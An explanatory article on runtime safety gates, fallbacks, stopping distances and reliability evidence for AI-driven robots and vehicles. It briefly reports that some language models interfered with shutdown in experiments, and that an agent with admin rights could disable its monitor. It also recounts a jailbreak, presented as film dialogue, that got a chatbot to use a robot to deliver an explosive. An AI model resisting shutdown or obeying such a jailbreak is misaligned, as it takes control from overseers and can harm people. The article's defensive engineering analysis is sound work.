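Looking one step ahead was enough in simulation, where the robot moved exactly as the equations predicted. With the same setting, the real robot strayed more than 11 metres. The calculation of the regions had ignored wheel slip and motor delays, so the fallback took longer to turn the robot round than the switch allowed for. Looking further ahead made up for this, but Jäger and colleagues found the right distance by trial and error. They suggest adding the missing physics to the calculation so that it could certify the margin.

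With two fallbacks, the main controller could stray slightly further before the switch intervened, an average of 0.44 metres in the idealised simulation, compared with 0.41 and 0.39 for the single fallbacks. On the real robot with a look-ahead of 0.5 seconds, however, the pair broke the 1-metre limit in 3 of 43 interventions, while the single fallbacks stayed within it in all 86 of theirs. The violations happened when the faster fallback took over directly.

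The researchers then let a neural network drive the robot around an urban test track, with a look-ahead of 0.6 seconds. In three runs, the robot never strayed more than 0.41 metres, and the fallbacks intervened about once per run, for at most 1.05 seconds. These runs show that the arrangement works on a real machine, but three are far too few to estimate how often it would fail.

### A car that brakes for what it can detect

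In both of these robots, the switch had usable measurements of the machine's position. A car also has to detect obstacles, and no amount of braking helps if it detects them too late. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, a paper with Sha among its co-authors, start from a conventional laser-based detector with a known limit. It always detects an obstacle at distance *x* if the obstacle's height *y* satisfies

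*y* ≥ *kx* + *b*,

where *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the algorithm. This limit also determines the highest safe speed. With invented values of *k* = 0.01 and *b* = 0.1 metres, the detector is certain to find a half-metre obstacle at 40 metres, so a car that brakes at 5 metres per second squared can travel at up to 20 metres per second, ignoring delays. An obstacle 0.3 metres high is certain to appear only at 20 metres, which lowers the limit to about 14 metres per second.

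If the learned software misses an obstacle that this detector finds, the fallback brakes. An earlier version braked for every obstacle in view, including those in other lanes. The new version uses the lane markings detected by the learned software to brake fully only for obstacles in the car's own lane, and it just releases the accelerator for those in the next lane.

Safety engineers normally do not let a fallback rely on the part it guards against. Bansal and colleagues allow a fallback to borrow information from that part if the information comes from a function that neither feeds the learned obstacle detector nor depends on it. The fallback may therefore use the lane markings, but not the output of an earlier processing step that the obstacle detector also uses, because a fault in that step could disable both the detector and the fallback.

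The guarantee covers only faults in obstacle detection. If lane detection fails as well, the new version is riskier than the old one. Suppose a lane fault on its own has a 50% chance of making the car's plan unsafe, a missed obstacle has an 80% chance of doing so, and the lane fault has a 50% chance of misleading the fallback. When both faults occur, the formulas in the paper give a risk of 50% for the old version, 70% for the new one and 90% with no fallback.

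How much this matters depends on how often the two faults occur together. In Bansal and colleagues' system, lane detection and obstacle detection use the same camera and laser data, so fog or glare could affect both even though neither uses the other's output. The proof also assumes stationary obstacles and working sensors. It extends to traffic moving away from the car, but not to a pedestrian crossing the road.

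### When the gate knows only part of the situation

Simplex could make it easier to replace learned systems, which developers do often. If a system's safety case (the documented argument, with evidence, that it is acceptably safe) depends only on the gate and the fallback, developers can install a new language model without writing a new safety case. In *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, a draft paper of mathematical proofs, Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) examine when this is true and find two ways it can fail.

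A gate can fail when a language model makes repeated attempts, because each one is another chance to find an action that the gate misses. If a gate's statistical test wrongly accepts 5% of dangerous actions and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 40% after 10 dangerous proposals and 92% after 50. The 5% rate is correct for a single proposal but understates the risk across all of them. This can happen even if the model isn't hostile, since planners routinely retry after a rejection.

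Wan and colleagues propose that the gate should first work out the whole set of actions it will permit, from what it knows about the situation. The safety case then has to limit the chance that this set contains any dangerous action at all. If it does, the limit holds for every possible generator, however often the generator tries. If the gate also calculates the set by fixed rules, the chance of an accident is at most

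Γ + η,

where Γ is the chance that the gate's estimate of the situation is ever wrong during the job, and η is the remaining risk in the fallback and the rest of the design.

This leads to the other failure, in which the gate cannot distinguish two situations and Γ may therefore be large. Suppose bin A holds either water or an acidic limescale remover, and the camera image is the same in both cases. Releasing the bleach is acceptable over water but dangerous over the acid. Let β be the chance that the gate refuses the release over water, and α the chance that it permits the release over acid. Let δ measure how much the gate's information differs between the two cases, from 0 (no difference) to 1 (complete separation).

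The gate permits the release over water with probability 1 − β. Over acid, its information differs by at most δ, so it must permit the release with probability at least 1 − β − δ. Therefore

α + β + δ ≥ 1.

If the images are identical, δ is 0, so a gate that permits 95% of the releases over water must also permit at least 95% of those over acid. If a cheap chemical sensor raises δ to 0.6, a gate that permits 90% of the safe releases must still permit at least 30% of the dangerous ones. A better language model in the gate wouldn't lower these minimums, because they depend on the information the gate receives and apply to any method of deciding.

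A designer can avoid the choice in three ways. The site can keep acids away from the belt, so that one of the two cases never arises. The gate can permit only actions safe in both cases, such as putting the bottle in an empty bin. Or the gate can hand over to the fallback, but the fallback must also be safe in both cases, and freezing above bin A doesn't meet that condition.

### The time and distance a stop takes

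The braking distance is only part of what a stop needs. A robot has to detect a person, decide to stop and pass the command to the motors, and both the robot and the person may keep moving in the meantime. The technical specification ISO/TS 15066, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in 2016 for robots working near people, adds these contributions together. The robot must start to stop while its distance from the person is still at least

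*v*ₕ(*T*ᵣ + *T*ₛ) + *v*ᵣ*T*ᵣ + *B* + *C* + *Z*.

*v*ₕ and *v*ᵣ are the speeds of the person and the robot towards each other, *T*ᵣ is the reaction time before braking starts, *T*ₛ is the braking time and *B* is the braking distance. *C* allows for a part of the body, such as an outstretched hand, that gets past the sensor before being detected. *Z* combines the specification's separate allowances for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot. If the system does not measure how fast people move, the designer assumes 1.6 metres per second, a brisk walk.

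Suppose a mobile robot travels at 1 metre per second and brakes at 2 metres per second squared. A sensor scan takes up to 0.1 seconds, the decision takes 0.02 seconds and the command takes 0.03 seconds to reach the motors, so *T*ᵣ is 0.15 seconds. Braking takes another 0.5 seconds.

| Contribution | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Person walks towards the robot | 1.6 × (0.15 + 0.5) | 1.04 m |
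| Robot moves before braking | 1 × 0.15 | 0.15 m |
| Robot brakes | 1²/(2 × 2) | 0.25 m |
| Reach past the sensor | Assumed | 0.20 m |
| Position errors | Assumed | 0.11 m |
| Total | | 1.75 m |

The person's movement accounts for more than half of the total. Slowing the robot to 0.5 metres per second reduces the distance to about 1.09 metres, mainly because the robot stops sooner and the person has less time to approach. If a language model took an extra 3 seconds to trigger the stop, the distance would grow by 7.8 metres, which is more space than many work areas have.

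All these times have to be worst cases. On the delivery robot, the switch took 0.028 milliseconds on average, but its slowest decision took 4.13 milliseconds, nearly 150 times as long. That was still a small part of the robot's 50-millisecond cycle. The neural network for the upright pole had much less room, since its slowest output took 3.98 milliseconds and the limit was 4.

A robot can travel some distance before it starts to brake, even when the stop command comes quickly. The corridor rover issued its command within 0.1 seconds of the box appearing, but at its top speed of 3 metres per second it could travel 30 centimetres in that time.

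### Three categories of stop

The international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, IEC 60204-1, defines three ways to stop.

| Category | What the machine does | Effect on the warehouse arm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cuts power to the motors at once | Mechanical brakes clamp the joints, and the arm may swing off its path |
| 1 | Brakes under control, then cuts power | The arm stops on its path, then the mechanical brakes hold it |
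| 2 | Brakes under control and keeps the power on | The arm stops on its path, and the motors hold it there |

An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1, so that the machine ends up without power. Category 0 is the roughest stop, but it depends on the fewest parts and works even if the motor controls have failed. If the gripper needs power to hold on, it will drop the bottle in either category. A category 2 stop keeps the gripper powered and allows a quick restart, but a fault in the controls could move the arm again, so a monitor has to check that the arm stays still.

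The best choice can change in the middle of a task. In *Physical AI Safety*, Gill-Lakhowal (2026) warns that stopping a physical action halfway can create its own risks. He recommends tests that, at random moments, withdraw the robot's permission to act and compare what it does next with the exit the site has approved. Such tests would eventually stop the warehouse arm with a bottle above an open bin. He also recommends recording how quickly the withdrawal reaches the motors. Testing the stop only between tasks would teach an engineer little about that delay or about what the robot does when interrupted.

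### When stopping is dangerous

A two-legged robot has to keep moving its joints to stay upright, so cutting its power makes it fall. The Wall Street Journal, in an article republished by Mint, reports that some models now weigh nearly 200 pounds (about 90 kilograms) and quotes a safety engineer who warns that such a robot could crush someone. Manufacturers told the Journal they knew of no serious injuries or deaths. An ISO expert panel is studying what happens when these robots lose stability and expects to publish a standard by mid-2028.

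Until then, manufacturers are choosing their own solutions. The German company Neura Robotics says that its 80-kilogram robot first tries to regain its balance and, if it can't, collapses onto itself instead of toppling over. Dexmate, a Californian company, avoids the problem with a heavy wheeled base. A wheeled robot can reach a safe state by losing power, but a legged one needs working sensors, computers and motors to do so, and these may be the parts that caused the alarm.

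Driverless cars have to decide where to stop. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres), at up to 7.7 miles per hour.

Cruise commissioned a review from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering company Exponent. According to the review, published in January 2024, the car's software had mistaken the collision for a side impact. Pulling over would often be sensible after a minor one, because it clears the lane. One of the car's cameras had the woman's legs in view until the final stop, but the software did not classify or track them. Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023 and changed the software so that the cars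 would stay where they were after a similar collision.

The car had already reached a safer state, then left it to carry out a prepared manoeuvre. Simplex alone doesn't prevent this kind of error. The manoeuvre may have worked as its designers intended, but the software chose the wrong one based on a wrong assessment of the situation. Before a fallback moves the machine, the system needs separate evidence that the way is clear, including underneath a car that has just hit somebody.

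Staying still can also cause trouble if many machines do it at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out many traffic lights, and Waymo's driverless cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic. According to Waymo, its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but so many cars requested confirmation that a backlog formed, and some waited in the road for an answer. Waymo suspended the service and later gave the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross more decisively.

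Such a queue can form suddenly. In an invented example, ten remote workers who need 30 seconds per request can answer 20 requests a minute. If 300 cars each ask for help once every half hour, 10 requests arrive per minute, which the workers can easily handle. If a power cut makes each car ask every five minutes, 60 arrive per minute and most of the cars have to wait. Each car's decision to wait is reasonable on its own, but a test with a single car would miss the problem, which arises because the cars share one fallback, the remote workers, and one event can make them all need it at the same time.

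### Keeping the stop path separate

For a Simplex system to work, Sha requires that faults in the complicated part cannot corrupt the simple part, that the simple part always runs in time, and that it works correctly despite those faults. A stop command that has to pass through the software it is meant to stop would fail the first requirement, because the command may never reach the motors if that software freezes.

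On the rover, Nesti and colleagues separated the neural network from the monitor and fallback by dividing a single computer into two isolated parts. They used a hypervisor, a small program that controls which part may use which processors, memory and connections. The network runs in one part, which also has the internet connection. The monitor and fallback run in the other, which is the only part that can reach the motors. On the upright pole, the monitor also checks whether the network's answers keep arriving on time and switches to the fallback if they don't.

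To separate the two parts, the researchers had to divide the processors and sockets between them, and they needed several attempts to get the parts to communicate. The parts still share a circuit board and a hypervisor, and a fault in either of these could disable both parts. A separate computer would remove some of these shared faults but add weight and use more power.

Robot manufacturers can now buy a version of this design. In June, NVIDIA (2026) announced Halos for Robotics, a combined computer and safety system. The company says the main chip contains a "safety island" with its own power, clocks and connections, physically isolated from the processors that run the AI. In one configuration, a hypervisor also separates the AI software from safety functions on a second operating system. According to NVIDIA, Agility is building parts of Halos into the system its two-legged robot, Digit,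 uses to detect people, and Agility's customers include Amazon and Toyota's Canadian factories. The Journal reports that when Halos launched, Agility's robots at one car-parts factory still worked inside a Plexiglas enclosure.

These are the companies' own descriptions. NVIDIA also cites more than 22,000 safety mechanisms in the chip and over 18,000 years of engineering work on vehicle safety. These numbers describe the effort behind the product but don't measure how often the finished robot fails to detect a person or how far it travels before it stops.

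An NVIDIA manager told the Journal that the "safety brain" and the "functional brain" need to communicate often, so that the robot can keep working when it is safe. This would reduce needless stops, but every message from the AI to the safety software is another way for a fault to spread. Designers can use the rule from Bansal and colleagues to test each message, by asking whether the fault that the safety software guards against could also have corrupted the message. Wan and colleagues describe one message that always fails this test, the generator's report of its own confidence. If the gate skips its check whenever the generator reports high confidence, an overconfident generator can get any action through.

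Software agents need the same separation, also because some language models have interfered with attempts to shut them down in experiments. An agent with administrator rights on the computer that runs its monitor could stop the monitor, perhaps by accident while clearing up unfamiliar processes. It is safer to put the cut-off on the servers that accept the agent's passwords, under an account that the agent cannot use. An administrator can then withdraw the agent's access even if the agent's computer no longer responds. But a transfer or deletion that the agent has already ordered may still go through, so the people who run those servers also need a way to cancel it.

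## What can be known about a failure that has never occurred

Engineers can push a balancing pole or throw a box in front of a rover to see whether the fallback works. But someone has to think of the problem first, and the test doesn't show how often it will arise in normal use. Accidents would supply some of this information, but well-protected machines have few. Kim and colleagues note that real-world robot datasets rarely contain catastrophic failures.

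### Three ways to have no data

| What is missing | Example in the warehouse | Evidence that engineers can still gather |
|---|---|---|
| Any occurrence of a known hazard | Bleach has never dripped into acid at this site | Chemistry, accidents elsewhere, staged trials with harmless liquids |
| The rate of a known kind of failure | The arm could drop a bottle but never has | The number of runs without a drop |
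| The idea of the failure | Nobody can give one in advance | Total time without harm, and limits that hold whatever the cause |

Engineers know what would happen in the bleach case and can test whether the safeguards would prevent it, but in the dropped bottle case they have to estimate the rate of an event they have never observed.

If nobody has imagined a failure, nobody can write a rule against it or test for it, and a monitor will detect it only if it affects something the monitor measures. Physical limits can still prevent harm from such a failure. A robot arm that cannot reach past its fence will not hit anyone on the other side, whatever makes it swing. A long period without injuries is also evidence about every cause of injury, including the unimagined ones, provided that people would notice an injury and the conditions stay the same.

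### What a clean record shows

Suppose each run fails with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A high failure rate would make a long clean record very unlikely, so statisticians look for the value of *p* at which the record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

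*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

By the rule of three, engineers who see no failures in *n* trials can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, because a higher rate would probably have produced at least one failure. This confidence isn't quite the same as a 95% probability that the rate is below that limit, which would also depend on what they had reason to believe before the test.

If each hour counts as one trial, 10,000 hours without a failure show only that the failure rate is below 3 in 10,000 per hour. A robot that fails on average once every four and a half months of continuous running could produce such a record. To show a rate below one in a million per hour, engineers need 3 million hours without a failure, or about 342 years for one robot. A fleet of 100 could finish in about three and a half years if every robot ran the same software in similar conditions. If one failure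 occurred, the 3 in the formula would become about 4.7, and the test would have to run more than 50% longer.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach a similar conclusion by another route. They consider an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate and sees *t* hours without a failure. For this observer, the chance of another *s* hours without one is

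*t* / (*t* + *s*).

A system that has run for some time without failure has an even chance of running that long again without failure. After 10,000 failure-free hours, it has an even chance of another 10,000, but only a 1% chance of another million. Someone who tests a system for 1,000 hours and expects it to run for a million must therefore be basing nearly all of that confidence on something other than the test.

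### Why more testing soon stops helping

Aircraft requirements are much stricter than one in a million. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) used a typical requirement, a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. A system that just met this requirement would run for more than 1.1 million years, on average, before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

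Butler and Finelli then considered whether developers could test less by using the record of bugs they had already fixed. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and on less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so each later fault takes longer to find and removing it makes less difference.

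Running several versions of a program and comparing their answers doesn't avoid the problem either. Suppose two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours. If they failed independently, they would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. Butler and Finelli point out that if they actually failed together once in 10 million hours, a thousand times as often, a century of testing would probably not reveal one joint failure.

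Testing faster than real time can help when a system seldom has to act. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system that receives one input a month, and takes a tenth of a second to test on each input, would need only 16 days of testing, compared with over a million years for one that receives ten inputs a second. An emergency stop acts rarely, so engineers can replay a lifetime of emergencies to its software overnight. But the monitor must also avoid triggering the stop during normal operation, which replaying emergencies doesn't test, and a real arm cannot brake thousands of times faster than usual.

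Regulators have had to work within these limits. Littlewood and Strigini cite guidelines for the British nuclear industry under which nobody could assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, however good it seemed. Civil aviation's guidelines set no numerical target for software errors because no available method could measure them with enough confidence. They relied on good development practice instead. Littlewood and Strigini did not think good practice was enough to show that the software met the very low failure rates that aircraft need.

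### After an update or a change of surroundings

A failure-free record applies only to the version of the software that produced it and the conditions in which it ran. Littlewood and Strigini observe that a bad fix can make a program worse by any amount, so developers can't assume that a new version is at least as reliable as the old one. Strictly, the count of failure-free hours restarts after each update, so a company that replaces its language model every few months would never accumulate much more than a few thousand hours per robot. If the company keeps the same gate and fallback, part of the record may remain valid, but only for the kinds of proposals that the gate has already received.

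The surroundings can change as well. Suppose that only 100 of the arm's 10,000 clean hours were with a wet belt. For wet belts alone, the rule of three gives a limit of 3 in 100 per hour. If a leaking roof then keeps the belt wet half the time, the record can't rule out a failure rate of 1.5 in 100 per hour, which is 50 times the original limit. The limit rises even if the arm is no worse than before, because most of the clean hours were with a dry belt and don't apply to a wet one.

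One response is to expand use in stages. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a method called confidence bootstrapping, in which developers run a new vehicle for a short period, use its clean record to justify a longer one, and repeat. This limits the risk while the evidence is weakest, but developers must still take some risk to get the evidence.

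### A simple part that may be perfect

Engineers can make stronger claims if one part of the system is simple enough that it may have no faults. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) developed this argument from work on the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system had to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. It has about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to believe that it is free of faults. The secondary system does much less and needs no software.

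The complex channel, A, and the simple one, B, fail as a pair only if both fail. B is imperfect if there is at least one demand on which it would fail. Littlewood and Rushby cautiously assume that an imperfect B fails every time A does. Under that assumption, the pair fails on a demand exactly when A fails on it and B is imperfect.

These two events are independent once their probabilities are known. B's perfection is a fixed fact about its design, so it gives no information about whether A will fail on this particular demand. The chance that the pair fails is therefore at most

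*p*_A × *p*_B,

where *p*_A is the chance that A fails on a demand and *p*_B is the chance that B is imperfect. If these are 1/1,000 and 1/100, the limit is 1 in 100,000.

This multiplication is not valid for two ordinary channels that each fail occasionally, because the same difficult demands may defeat both. Where it is valid, it greatly reduces testing. Directly demonstrating a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 for the pair would take about 300,000 test demands without a failure, while demonstrating 1 in 1,000 for channel A takes about 3,000. The evidence for the remaining factor of 100 comes from proofs and inspection of channel B.

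The result assumes that the tests of A resemble real use. It also depends on the figure for B, which expresses how strongly experts believe that B is perfect. Littlewood and Rushby acknowledge that nobody had experience of assessing such a probability. They chose 1/100 as a cautious value.

Both channels may also fail for a shared reason, such as a faulty sensor or a mistake in the safety requirements. Littlewood and Rushby add a probability *C* for this, which makes the limit

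*C* + (1 − *C*) × *p*_A × *p*_B.

The suggested value of *C*, 1 in 100,000, doubles the total to about 2 in 100,000. If engineers then reduced both *p*_A and *p*_B to 1/10,000, the product would fall to 1 in 100 million, but the total would still be about 1 in 100,000. Once the product is far smaller than *C*, only evidence about shared causes can strengthen the claim much.

B also has to check for the right thing. In May 1997, an American Airlines Airbus A300 stalled repeatedly, and its main instrument displays went blank while the pilots were trying to recover. A monitor had triggered a reset because it treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data, but the aircraft really was rolling that fast. Littlewood and Rushby point out that the monitor worked as specified, so even a perfect implementation of that specification would have done the same.

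A shared mistake can also suppress a valid warning. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate device measured the fuel level and could raise an alarm, but the warning computer ignored it unless both main fuel computers had failed. One of them could no longer send commands to the pumps but still counted as healthy, so the device was ignored.

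### Whether a language model could count as "possibly perfect"

Littlewood and Rushby do not discuss language models, but their strict definition of perfection gives a fairly clear answer. A perfect monitor never fails, so one failure in testing disproves the claim of perfection, they say, and the whole channel must be replaced. GPT-4 dismissed 11% of the dangerous anomalies in the air taxi tests, and RoboGuard's trusted model sometimes left out a rule. For monitors like these, *p*_B is therefore 1, and the limit for the pair is *p*_A.

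Such a monitor may still prevent many accidents. The formula does not include this benefit, so engineers have to measure how often the monitor catches dangerous cases that the other parts miss.

A newer model might get through 3,000 trials without a mistake, which would put its miss rate below 1 in 1,000 for similar cases. That would be useful, but far from showing that the model is perfect. Engineers normally believe a system is perfect because its design is simple and has been proved to meet a precise specification. A language model has billions of parameters, and nobody has a precise specification of "dangerous" for it to meet. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues) extends the argument to a simple channel that is only "quasi-perfect", but a monitor with a measurable miss rate of several per cent would hardly qualify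 as quasi-perfect either.

An exception in principle is a model that runs with fixed settings and can receive only 200 possible inputs, because engineers could test all 200. But they could then replace the model with a table of the 200 answers.

It makes more sense to treat the language model as part of channel A and look for a simple B. In the warehouse, B could be a scale under each bin and a short program that blocks the release of any item into a bin that isn't empty. This would keep bleach away from limescale remover without having to recognise either, and engineers could plausibly verify the program. The drawback is that every item would need its own bin. The scale might also fail to register a small puddle of acid in the bottom of a bin, and that kind of mistake belongs in *C*.

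### Combining a clean record with earlier evidence

Experts usually know something about a system before testing it, for example that a similar version has worked for years. Bayesian inference combines such beliefs with new data, but it normally requires a probability for every possible failure rate, which few experts can honestly supply. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) introduced conservative Bayesian inference. The expert states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, and the method finds the worst conclusion compatible with them.

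Suppose an engineer is 90% confident that the arm fails at most once in 100,000 runs, has no further opinion, and wants to claim that it fails at most once in 10,000. The worst case puts the whole 90% at exactly 1 in 100,000. It puts the other 10% just above 1 in 10,000, bad enough to break the claim but good enough to have a fair chance of passing the test. After *n* clean runs, the confidence in the claim is at least

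0.9 × (1 − 0.00001)^*n* / [0.9 × (1 − 0.00001)^*n* + 0.1 × (1 − 0.0001)^*n*].

The engineer's confidence is about 96% after 10,000 clean runs and 99% after 30,000. If the engineer had started with 50% confidence, 10,000 clean runs would raise it to only 71%. The method prevents people from adding unstated assumptions, but it can't correct a starting belief that was too optimistic.

Salako and Muhammad (2025) also stress in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* that the results are conservative only for a particular claim and statistical model. If one run affects the next, even slightly, the results can change considerably.

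Poor records cause another difficulty. Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a vehicle's monitor that is wrong four times in 50,000 decisions. A log that records only "four errors" doesn't show how many were missed dangers and how many were needless interventions. They found that even cautious use of such a log can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions. Better logging is not always enough, because when a monitor makes a car brake and no accident follows, somebody has to work out what would have happened if it had not braked.

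### Why nearly every alarm about a rare hazard is false

Suppose a hazard arises in 1 of every 100,000 runs. A monitor detects it 95% of the time and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless runs.

| In 100,000 runs | Alarms | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hazardous run | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 99,999 harmless runs | About 1,000 | About 98,999 |

About one alarm in 1,050 is real (0.95 / (0.95 + 1,000)). At 200 runs a day, the staff would deal with two false alarms every day and a real one about every year and a half.

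Better detection would hardly change this. Even if the monitor caught every hazard, only about one alarm in 1,000 would be real. For half the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 105,000. By the rule of three, demonstrating a rate this low would take about 316,000 harmless runs without a false alarm, or more than four years at this site. A conformal threshold can hold false alarms near a chosen rate, but setting it for a rate this low would take a similar number of runs.

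A second check on each alarm is more practical. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first monitor's, about one in 12 remaining alarms would be real. However, the two checks together would catch only 90% of hazards. If the same wet label caused errors in both monitors, the improvement would be smaller.

Two false alarms a day are tolerable if the arm puts the bottle on a drip tray and resumes after a quick check, but not if each alarm requires evacuating the building.

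### What staged and simulated hazards can add

The 95% detection rate in this example also needs evidence. At this site, the hazard arises about once every 500 days. To show a miss rate below 5%, engineers need about 60 hazards without a miss, and waiting for that many real ones would take 82 years.

They can stage them in a week instead. Fault injection means causing a fault on purpose, for instance by freezing the camera image, cutting a network connection or putting a leaking bottle of coloured water on the belt. If the safeguards deal with 300 staged leaks, the rule of three puts their failure rate below 1% for leaks of that sort. The overall risk is

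(rate of leaks) × (chance that the safeguards fail when there is a leak).

Fault injection measures only how often the system fails to handle a leak once one occurs. If that failure rate is below 1 in 100 and leaks occur in 1 of 100,000 runs, the risk is below 1 in 10 million per run. The rate of leaks has to come from other evidence, such as the supplier's records of damaged bottles.

Engineers can simulate rare conditions more often than they occur, then adjust the results to match their real frequency. Suppose a robot arm handles a wet bottle in 1 of 10,000 real runs. An engineer simulates 10,000 runs, makes the bottle wet in half of them, and sees the arm drop 50 of the 5,000 wet bottles but none of the dry ones. The chance of dropping a wet bottle is about 1%, so the estimated rate of drops in normal use is 1% × 1/10,000, or one in a million. If bottles had been wet only as often as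 in normal use, the simulation would have included about one wet bottle and probably no drops.

Salako and Muhammad note that methods like this usually need a validated model of the real conditions. If wet plastic is more slippery in the warehouse than in the simulator, the estimate will be too low, and more simulated runs will only make the wrong estimate look more precise. A simulator that calculates only movements and forces also cannot show failures caused by chemical reactions, such as the release of chlorine.

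The closest designers can come to testing for failures they have not imagined is to have outsiders invent hazards and keep them secret until the test. If a language-model monitor catches 45 of 50 such hazards, it evidently doesn't depend on the designers' list. But the 90% detection rate applies to hazards that somebody could think of, and the ones that nobody thinks of may be harder to detect.

It is also difficult to infer from software passing a severe test that it would pass a milder one. Engineers who load a bridge with twice its normal traffic learn something about every lighter load. Littlewood and Strigini argue that software usually has no comparable scale of stress, so they regard stress testing mainly as a way to find bugs. For example, a robot that stops correctly when its camera goes dead may still drive on when the camera keeps sending the same picture.

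## The arguments for and against relying on layered safeguards

Layered safeguards are several protections arranged so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. Engineers can judge these protections by counting accidents when accidents are frequent. They cannot do this for a failure that has never occurred, so supporters and critics both argue from how the systems are structured and from accidents in other machines. Their premises hold for some systems but not others.

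### Acting without knowing the cause

A safeguard can prevent an accident without identifying its cause. The F-16's automatic system rescued the unconscious student pilot by calculating that the aircraft was about to hit the ground and pulling up. It did not have to detect that he had passed out, and it would have done the same for a distracted pilot or a faulty autopilot. Similarly, a warehouse arm can brake whenever its grip loosens, whether the cause is bleach, cooking oil or a worn pad. Designers then need to list only the dangerous outcomes, such as a dropped load, which are far fewer than the causes. This is probably the best argument for safeguards against failures that have not happened before.

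The argument for layered safeguards fails if the problem doesn't affect anything the monitor measures. For example, chlorine rising from a bin would not loosen the grip or slow the arm, so the monitor would miss it. The argument also fails if the same event disables the fallback, or if the fallback leaves the system in a dangerous state, as when the arm freezes while holding the leaking bottle above bin A. Engineers can check for each of these problems without accident data, but only for events they have thought of.

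People can also overcount the layers. A monitor and the fallback it triggers form a single layer, because both have to work. Suppose the monitor misses 5% of dangerous cases and the fallback fails in 2% of the cases where an alarm triggers it. The chance of harm in a dangerous case is

0.05 + (0.95 × 0.02) = 0.069,

or 6.9%. Someone who treated the two parts as independent layers would multiply 5% by 2% and get 0.1%, which is 69 times too low.

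### Hazards that the designers never listed

A pretrained language model can supply knowledge about a hazard that has never occurred at the site and that no designer wrote a rule for, such as mixing bleach and acid.

A language model helps most when the failure is new to the site but familiar elsewhere. If nobody has ever described the hazard, the model has to infer it from related facts, and no test can measure how often it would succeed. A model that readily flags possible dangers will also flag harmless jobs, as GPT-4o did when it held up or rejected about half of the safe commands in the SafeGate tests. The argument supports adding such a model as an extra source of alarms, but not removing another safeguard because the model is there.

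*Beyond alignment* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, *Science Robotics*, 2026) argues for this kind of knowledge. Both lead authors also worked on RoboGuard. A chatbot can refuse to explain how to build a bomb whatever the circumstances, but a robot has to judge the same action differently depending on the circumstances. In Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026), senior author George Pappas gives the example that a robot may pour hot water into a mug but not onto someone's hand. Robey adds that older robots could often shut down at preset limits because engineers could anticipate most of the risks.

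One proposal is to use three lines of defence: explicit written rules in the model's instructions, safety checks at several stages of the system, and training data that includes information about safety. The written rules and the training both act on the model itself, so one successful trick may defeat both. Penn Engineering describes a case in which someone got past the manufacturer's protections by presenting instructions as film dialogue, and the chatbot used a robot to deliver an explosive device. After such a trick, only the checks outside the model could still stop the robot.

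### Trusting the system instead of the model

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby argue for outside checks in *Assurance of AI Systems from a Dependability Perspective* (2024). Engineers of critical systems normally want a nearly complete understanding of every critical part, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider infeasible for learned models. They would rather minimize the need to trust a model than look for evidence that it is trustworthy. They do this by guarding it with simpler systems, some of which engineers can verify by conventional means. As with Littlewood and Rushby's simple channel, the evidence for such a guard can come from proof and inspection instead of from accidents.

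Bloomfield and Rushby also concede the main difficulty, which is that a guard may itself need machine learning. A guard on a driverless car, for example, usually needs it to locate other vehicles. In such cases they recommend different kinds of sensors and methods, and learned parts that each work only in narrow, well-understood conditions. This reduces the trust that people must place in machine learning but doesn't remove it.

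*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) suggests how to expose the assumptions that still have to be trusted. It discusses assurance cases, in which an argument based on evidence justifies each claim about a system, and calls for deductive steps, so that the conclusion must be true if the premises are. For example, two layers that each catch 90% of dangerous actions together catch 99% only if their misses are independent, so a deductive argument for the 99% figure must include independence as a premise. Stating this premise doesn't make it true, but it shows a reviewer which evidence is missing.

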